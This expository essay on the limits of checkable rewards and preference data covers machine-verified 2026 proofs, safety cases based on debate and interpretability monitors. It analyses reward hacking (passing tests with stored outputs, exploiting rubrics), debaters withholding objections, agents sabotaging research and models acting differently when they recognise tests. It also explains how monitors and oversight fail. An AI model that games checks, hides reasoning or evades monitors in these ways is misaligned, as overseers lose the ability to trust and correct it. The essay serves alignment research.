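F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy + 4)(xy + 1) + z(xy + 1)³, 3xy²(3xy + 4) + 3xz(xy + 1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

The function's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the function has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check all three values by hand. At the second point, for instance, xy + 1 and 3xy + 4 both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate is 9/16 − 13/16 = −1/4. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the function in the proof assistant Isabelle.

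People had failed to find this function, but annotators could easily have judged it correctly by doing the arithmetic, so the only obstacle for preference data would have been that no model had yet produced it.

The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, announced in November 2026, takes far more work to judge. The conjecture concerns how many bits of its input a quantum computer has to read to answer a yes-or-no question. When the input has a hidden repeating pattern, a quantum computer can need exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary one. The theorem rules out such an advantage on random inputs. It shows that some bit always has a substantial influence on the quantum computer's answer, so an ordinary computer can keep reading influential bits until the rest hardly affect the answer.

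The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and the proof assistant Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson reports that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. Four of them, who had settled a special case in August, wrote an exposition.

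The third result is the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Computer scientists had relied for 27 years on this hypothesis, which holds that, for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on problems with n variables. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The algorithm also counts the solutions. OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), and both companies produced Lean proofs. Two researchers soon posted simpler arguments, according to Computational Complexity.

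Anthropic labeled its own paper "Human understanding: some parts". Other results were even harder to read. OpenAI released 372 results on October 6, and the next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Lean accepted the proof, but Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

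Many annotators would probably have preferred a clearly written but faulty paper to that one. A proof checker can therefore help both with responses that people can't produce and with those they can't judge. The supply of such results hasn't slowed. By late November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) also reported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

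### What the developers disclose about training

The developers' accounts don't establish that training on checkable rewards produced these results. Anthropic's statement on the 3-SAT algorithm describes the model's output and the lack of human input, and PSI describes its run. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's research system contributed and how much the underlying model did.

Anthropic gives more detail about another result, a lower bound related to the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. Anthropic does not say here how it had trained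 the model.

Checking can help a great deal without any training. A model that writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of writing at least one in 30,000 attempts, and a proof checker will identify it. Some of the 2026 results may be due in large part to this kind of search.

There is good general evidence that training on checkable rewards works. Yang and colleagues conclude that it can substantially improve reasoning in mathematics and code, and they point to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as strong systems that combine reinforcement learning with large-scale pretraining. It is reasonable to suspect that such training also contributed to the 2026 results, but no one outside the companies knows how much it contributed compared with pretraining on human writing or more computation.

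The distinction matters less than it may seem for the argument about preference data. However they were trained, these models produced correct answers that were in no one's preference data, and people could verify those answers. The results can't show that checkable rewards alone would have been enough.

### When the checker is wrong

Proof checkers rarely accept a false proof, but software test suites can accept a faulty program because no test covers the fault. They can also reject a correct program, for example because it prints its results in an unexpected format.

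Random rejections mostly slow training down. If a test suite rejects every wrong program and a random 40% of correct ones, correct programs still receive an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones receive 0. The model gets fewer successes to learn from, but every program it is rewarded for is correct. Systematic rejections do more harm. If the tests always reject correct programs that use an unusual method, as a beyond-human solution may well do, the model learns to avoid that method, much as Yue and Vance's students learned to refuse questions about the capitals of former states.

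Wrong acceptances are more dangerous because training can seek them out. Suppose a model can pass the tests with a trick, such as storing the expected outputs instead of computing them, and that it starts out using the trick in one attempt out of 1,000. The share of passing attempts that are correct then depends on how often the model can really solve the problem:

| Attempts that solve the problem | Passing attempts that are correct |
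|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 90.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Training doesn't reduce the share of passing responses that exploit a loophole, because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing response to a prompt by the same factor. A loophole that hardly matters on easy problems can account for all the passing responses on hard ones, which are the problems where developers hope to surpass people.

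Reading a few passing programs would reveal this trick. Developers could then add tests with new inputs, which programs that return stored outputs would fail. Subtler faults are harder to catch, since a reviewer has to recognise the fault before anyone can write a test for it. Checking only the final answer can also reward a wrong argument that happens to reach the right number.

### Checking the statement itself

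Even a checker that makes no mistakes checks only what someone has formalised. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem written in a file, but not that the theorem is the one people had in mind. In the documentation for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, quoted by Novaknown, Anthropic acknowledges that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". The company kept the file containing the theorem statement short so that a reader could compare it with the paper.

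OpenAI's Lean proof shows that such differences do occur. The company's paper gives a running time of 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), but the theorem in the Lean file has (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both exponents grow more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so either version refutes the hypothesis. Szeider read the formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Both companies' Lean proofs also define running time on a theoretical model of a computer rather than the more realistic model in the papers. Novaknown reports that an outside researcher, Carlos Toledo, has since supplied checks that connect the two models, though he still thinks a person has to read the Lean definition of the hypothesis to judge whether it matches the textbook one.

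A correct statement can also fail to capture what someone wanted. A person who asks for a faster way to solve 3-SAT probably has actual problems to solve. By Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's algorithm is only an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it won't save that person any computing time. The algorithm still answers the question that was posed, which was about what happens as problems grow without limit. But an AI system that met a request for useful software in the same way would satisfy the formal requirement without helping the person who made the request.

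Writing things down formally can take surprising effort even in mathematics. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Lance Fortnow discusses a classic theorem about randomised algorithms. Claude had little trouble formalising the main probabilistic argument in the proof. The hard part was formalising the fact that a computer can combine a few strings bit by bit in polynomial time, which is so obvious that Fortnow's write-up had left it out. He had meant to explain why some of OpenAI's results lacked Lean proofs, including the theorem that randomness gives no extra power to computers with very little memory. After he had drafted the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of that theorem, so the range of what people can formalise is clearly growing.

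Understanding is harder to formalise than truth. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he had none. The Jacobian counterexample takes only a few lines of algebra, but it too can be checked without being fully understood. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen can explain which products of variables appear in the function but not why they have the coefficients they do. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and asked outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. If mathematicians want explanations as well as theorems, a reward for accepted proofs leaves out part of what they want.

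### Rubrics, model judges and other substitutes

Most tasks have no proof checker or test suite. To use the same training loop for them, developers replace the checking program with a less exact way of scoring answers. A common substitute is a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a language model checks one by one. For a medical question, the rubric might include naming the likely cause, asking about other medicines and saying when to see a doctor.

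Replacing one vague judgment with a rubric of several narrower ones is often an improvement, but a rubric ignores anything it doesn't list. If none of a rubric's ten items mentions doses, an answer that meets all ten but recommends a dangerous dose scores 10, while a careful answer that misses one item scores 9. Models optimised hard against a rubric tend to find such omissions. In the medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout*, the training score kept rising after the more reliable score had started to fall. Model judges without a rubric can consider the whole answer, but the models they score can learn to exploit them too.

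Yang and colleagues also describe rewards that need no outside judge, such as agreement among a model's own answers to the same question. If 60% of the answers agree on a result, this reward makes that result more common, whether it is right or wrong. Rewards based on what happens in an environment, such as winning a game or changing a file in the required way, give better evidence, at least about the outcome the developers chose to measure.

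The survey sorts these methods into levels. At the lowest level, people judge every response. Next, they build a reusable evaluator for training, then rewards stop depending on human evaluation, and then models begin to create their own tasks and environments. At the highest level, an idealised system improves its policy, rewards, tasks and environments together. Yang and colleagues stress that a higher level doesn't mean a better aligned system, and they too warn about policies and evaluators that adapt to each other.

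### Where human judgment returns

The strongest argument for checkable rewards is that a system trained on them need not be limited by human examples or opinions. Silver and Sutton object to having experts judge an action before seeing its consequences, and checkable rewards avoid this problem because they come from running the program or checking the proof. On a task with a sound and complete checker, the limit on preference data is irrelevant.

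Few of the things people mean by alignment have such a checker. A program can compare an agent's claim that it ran the tests with a log of what it ran. It can't generally confirm that the agent mentioned everything the user would want to know, or that it gave its real reason for recommending a plan. Developers can test new software for side effects they have thought of, such as deleting a user's files, but no finite list of tests covers every kind of damage. People also disagree about which values the program should reward.

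Preference data is not automatically a good substitute, because annotators can also miss a deleted file or a misleading omission. Partial checkers are still valuable because people no longer have to notice the faults that a program reliably catches.

The two kinds of training can also support each other. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, and training against a proof checker raises that to one attempt in two. Developers can then use the trained model as the reference policy, π_ref, for a new set of comparisons. A policy that gives only correct proofs has a coverage coefficient of 1,000 relative to the old model and 2 relative to the new one. Step 2 of the argument, that preference data covers beyond-human behaviour poorly, therefore fails for these proofs. Developers could also show people only proofs the checker accepted and ask which is clearer. People can judge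 clarity even when they could never have found the proofs themselves.

In other beyond-human work, a program can check only part of the result. If an AI system planned how to run a hospital, a program could confirm that the plan stayed within budget and staffed every shift. People would still have to judge whether the plan treated patients acceptably, possibly before they could see any of its consequences.

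## What a guarantee for a beyond-human system would have to state

A hospital that relied on an AI system's plan would want a guarantee about the whole plan, including the parts that no program can check. Such a guarantee would have to specify:

- the standard, meaning whose judgment counts as correct and what help that person gets
- the situations it covers, which have to include the ones the system meets in use as well as those in an old dataset
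- how often the system may fail
- what happens if the policy learns to exploit its judge
- the assumptions it depends on, in a form that somebody can check

Theorists and developers can already offer five forms of guarantee, but none supplies all of this.

| Form of guarantee | Comparator | What must be covered | What must be correct | What is left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-data: see "Theorems about fixed data: what they certify and what they leave open" | A policy that the comparisons represent well | The comparator's responses, or their features | The labels, and the assumed link between choices and reward | Better policies outside the data; errors that evaluators share |
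| Baseline: see "Theorems about never doing worse than a baseline" | The policy already in use | The new policy's behaviour, through fresh tests or reweighted records | The judgments made in the test | Faults the baseline already has; harm too rare for tests to show |
| Online: see "Theorems about collecting new comparisons during training" | The best policy the learner can represent, usually under a KL penalty | Responses the learner can find by sampling or exploring | The feedback on each new response | Good responses that are too hard to find; errors that evaluators share |
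| Assisted-judge: see "Theorems about judges assisted by AI" | The answer a person would reach after checking everything relevant | The subquestions and arguments that come up in training | People's answers to small questions | Truths that people can't confirm through argument; true but slanted reports |
| Machine-checked: see "Results from systems trained on machine-checkable rewards" | A formal specification | Every output the system releases | The checker and the specification | Anything the specification omits |

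### Whose judgment counts

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind proposes amplified oversight as the standard for outputs that people can't judge unaided. AI systems would be used to amplify the signal that human overseers give. The goal is accurate feedback on each output, even in situations that people can't directly understand.

An AI system's explanation can be convincing and still be in bad faith, so asking for one isn't enough. The training protocol has to give people good reason to expect honest explanations to beat dishonest ones. The feedback should also take account of a system's real reasons for acting, even when the system can't put them into words. For example, a system might recommend a treatment because of a faint pattern across millions of patient records that has no short description, and debate can't easily test a reason like that.

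Google DeepMind planned to focus on debate, mainly because of its theoretical properties. The company also expects human bias to affect every method of oversight, and suggests avoiding situations where bias is extreme or correcting for it with a model of how people make mistakes.

Amplified oversight, more commonly called scalable oversight, remains a research goal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

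### When mistakes can be corrected

*Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes situation, a single decision can do serious and irreversible harm.

In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to anticipate every situation. Suppose a system drafts replies to customers, and a new product brings questions unlike any in its training data. Its replies may be poor for a week, but staff correct them, developers retrain the system on the new questions, and little harm is done. Continued online training therefore handles distribution shift, the difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now faces.

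Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost if the system behaves well afterwards, k the delay, in decisions, before new data affects the system, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system to lose at most about ρk√T more in total than an aligned one would. Ignoring constants, if ρ is $1 and k is 100, the limit is $100,000 over a million decisions, or ten cents each, and $1 million over 100 million decisions, or one cent each. But if a single decision could cost $1 billion, the limit over 100 million decisions would be $1 quadrillion, which is more than the world's total wealth, so it would offer no protection.

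The √T rate has a standard proof for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Nobody has proved it for neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold.

The argument also assumes a perfect training objective, so it doesn't allow for evaluators who are consistently wrong. Christiano makes this assumption deliberately, to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing rare catastrophes. He warns that low stakes don't make a system safe, because a situation can deteriorate through many small steps that nobody understands.

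### How many failures are too many

A system with an error rate of 0.1% makes about 1,000 errors in a million decisions. When the system answers customer-service questions, staff could correct that many bad replies. If any one of the errors could cause a disaster, the rate would have to be far lower, and it would be very hard to confirm by testing that it was low enough.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million decisions, a developer needs about three million random tests without a failure. A system with a failure rate of one in a million would pass n such tests with probability (1 − 0.000001)^n, which falls to 5% at about three million tests. The tests also have to resemble real use. If 2% of next month's requests are of a new kind, and the system fails on 10% of those, these failures alone add 0.2 percentage points to its error rate.

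Aircraft designers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is 10,000 aircraft flying continuously for 34 years. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that designers instead argue from the aircraft's design that it meets the target, and nobody measures the rate directly. AI developers can't yet make a comparable argument, because they lack records of past failure rates, systems whose behaviour stays the same over time, and a manageable list of the ways a system can fail.

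### Errors that the judge misses

An error rate measured before training can be badly misleading afterwards. Suppose 9% of a system's reports contain an obvious fault, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 1% contain a subtle fault, which they catch 5% of the time. Reviewers then catch 86% of the faulty reports. If training on their verdicts removes all the obvious faults and leaves the subtle ones, reviewers will catch only 5% of the remaining faulty reports.

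Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this to happen when AI agents take over alignment research. Training on human approval concentrates an agent's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive them. The agent may also make kinds of mistakes that people wouldn't, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model being tested.

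A guarantee therefore has to hold even for policies that have had every opportunity to exploit the judge. Prover–estimator debate offers such a guarantee in theory, as long as people correctly answer the small questions left at the end of the debate.

### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety engineers use them in other industries, and several AI companies have promised safety cases or similar documents for future systems. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They focus on the danger that the agent sabotages research, for instance by faking results.

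The agent works in an offline data centre, where it might run for 12 hours and do one or two weeks' worth of human work. It sends back a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. Questions that involve value judgments are outside its remit. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. At any such point, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
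3. During use, online training keeps the share of mistakes below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Online training supports the third claim. Every action the agent takes is debated, and the model retrains regularly on the verdicts, so the guarantee extends to new situations the agent encounters. A separate checking version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

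Buhl and colleagues extend Christiano's limit on total losses to

ρk√T + ρε′T

The second term is the loss from mistakes that remain after training has converged. If ρ is $1 and ε′ is 0.1%, the upper bound on the average loss per decision falls towards a tenth of a cent as T grows, but no lower.

The fourth claim depends on sabotage needing many bad actions. Suppose it takes 20, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%, or one mistake per run. If mistakes are independent, the chance of 20 in one run is less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 19 runs out of 20, and takes 20 bad actions in the other, has the same average. Resetting the data centre stops mistakes from building up across runs, but it doesn't prevent 20 from happening in a single run. A limit on the average therefore isn't enough without some limit on how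 mistakes cluster.

Buhl and colleagues are frank about what is missing, and they say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. These are the main gaps:

- **Exploration.** A debater might avoid trying a winning strategy so that training never reinforces it, for example by never raising an objection that it doesn't want people to learn about. Nobody knows how to rule this out. One idea is to take the best of many answers from a trusted model and treat that as the least the debater should have found.
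- **Stability.** The sketch relies on prover–estimator debate, which needs stable arguments to be useful. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence on this blank.
- **Human judgment.** Developers can look for systematic errors by comparing judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, although judges may do worse on questions that have no known answer.
- **The form of the argument.** A debater could use one word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only one subclaim would not notice.

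In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims fail. Retraining after a disaster is too late, and a single mistake may be enough to cause one. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding debates about possible actions before the system takes them. They expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it.

### Assumptions that someone can check

A safety case makes a guarantee's assumptions visible, so reviewers can challenge them. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses DeepMind's argument that its AI systems weren't capable of scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Part of the argument assumed that oversight of AI systems inside the company would work at least as well as oversight of its employees.

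The review objects that the safety case doesn't describe this oversight in enough detail. Ordinary oversight has failed to prevent serious harm at other organisations, such as the trading firm Knight Capital. AI systems can produce more work than people can review, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way. If AI systems also help write the monitoring software and the logs, the oversight depends on the systems it is supposed to check.

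Even when each piece of evidence is sound, people can combine the pieces badly. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a misaligned system. All three would miss it one time in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but could miss it one time in ten if they shared a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research is especially prone to this, because AI agents share training data and methods, and that existing forms of debate don't solve the problem. Later results expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment, developers may have put a misaligned system to work before anyone finds the mistake.

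*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a broader criticism based on established safety engineering. Engineers in other industries use a safety case throughout a system's life, starting during design, to identify and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify releasing a finished system. For a beyond-human system, following the older practice would mean deciding before training what evidence would show that the judges had failed.

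### Evidence from inside the model

Almost all the evidence considered so far comes from judging a system's outputs. Researchers can also examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. This might reveal faults that evaluators miss, because it doesn't depend on whether the output convinces them.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's activations in words, and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. They used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings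 with other methods. The findings matter for any guarantee based on testing, because three million clean trials prove little if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

Simpler tools check for one kind of fault at a time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating on its task. Goodfire built probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect that signal while the model runs.

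Developers have practical reasons to want such tools soon. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less by reading what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier and explained it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

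Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

Even a fairly accurate monitor would leave people with many false alarms to check. Suppose a system makes 1,000 harmful decisions in a million, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It catches 900 harmful decisions, misses 100 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. Checking each alarm may be difficult if the decision is beyond human ability. The 90% figure would have to come from tests on known harmful decisions, and the monitor might do worse on kinds of harm that nobody has yet learned to recognise.
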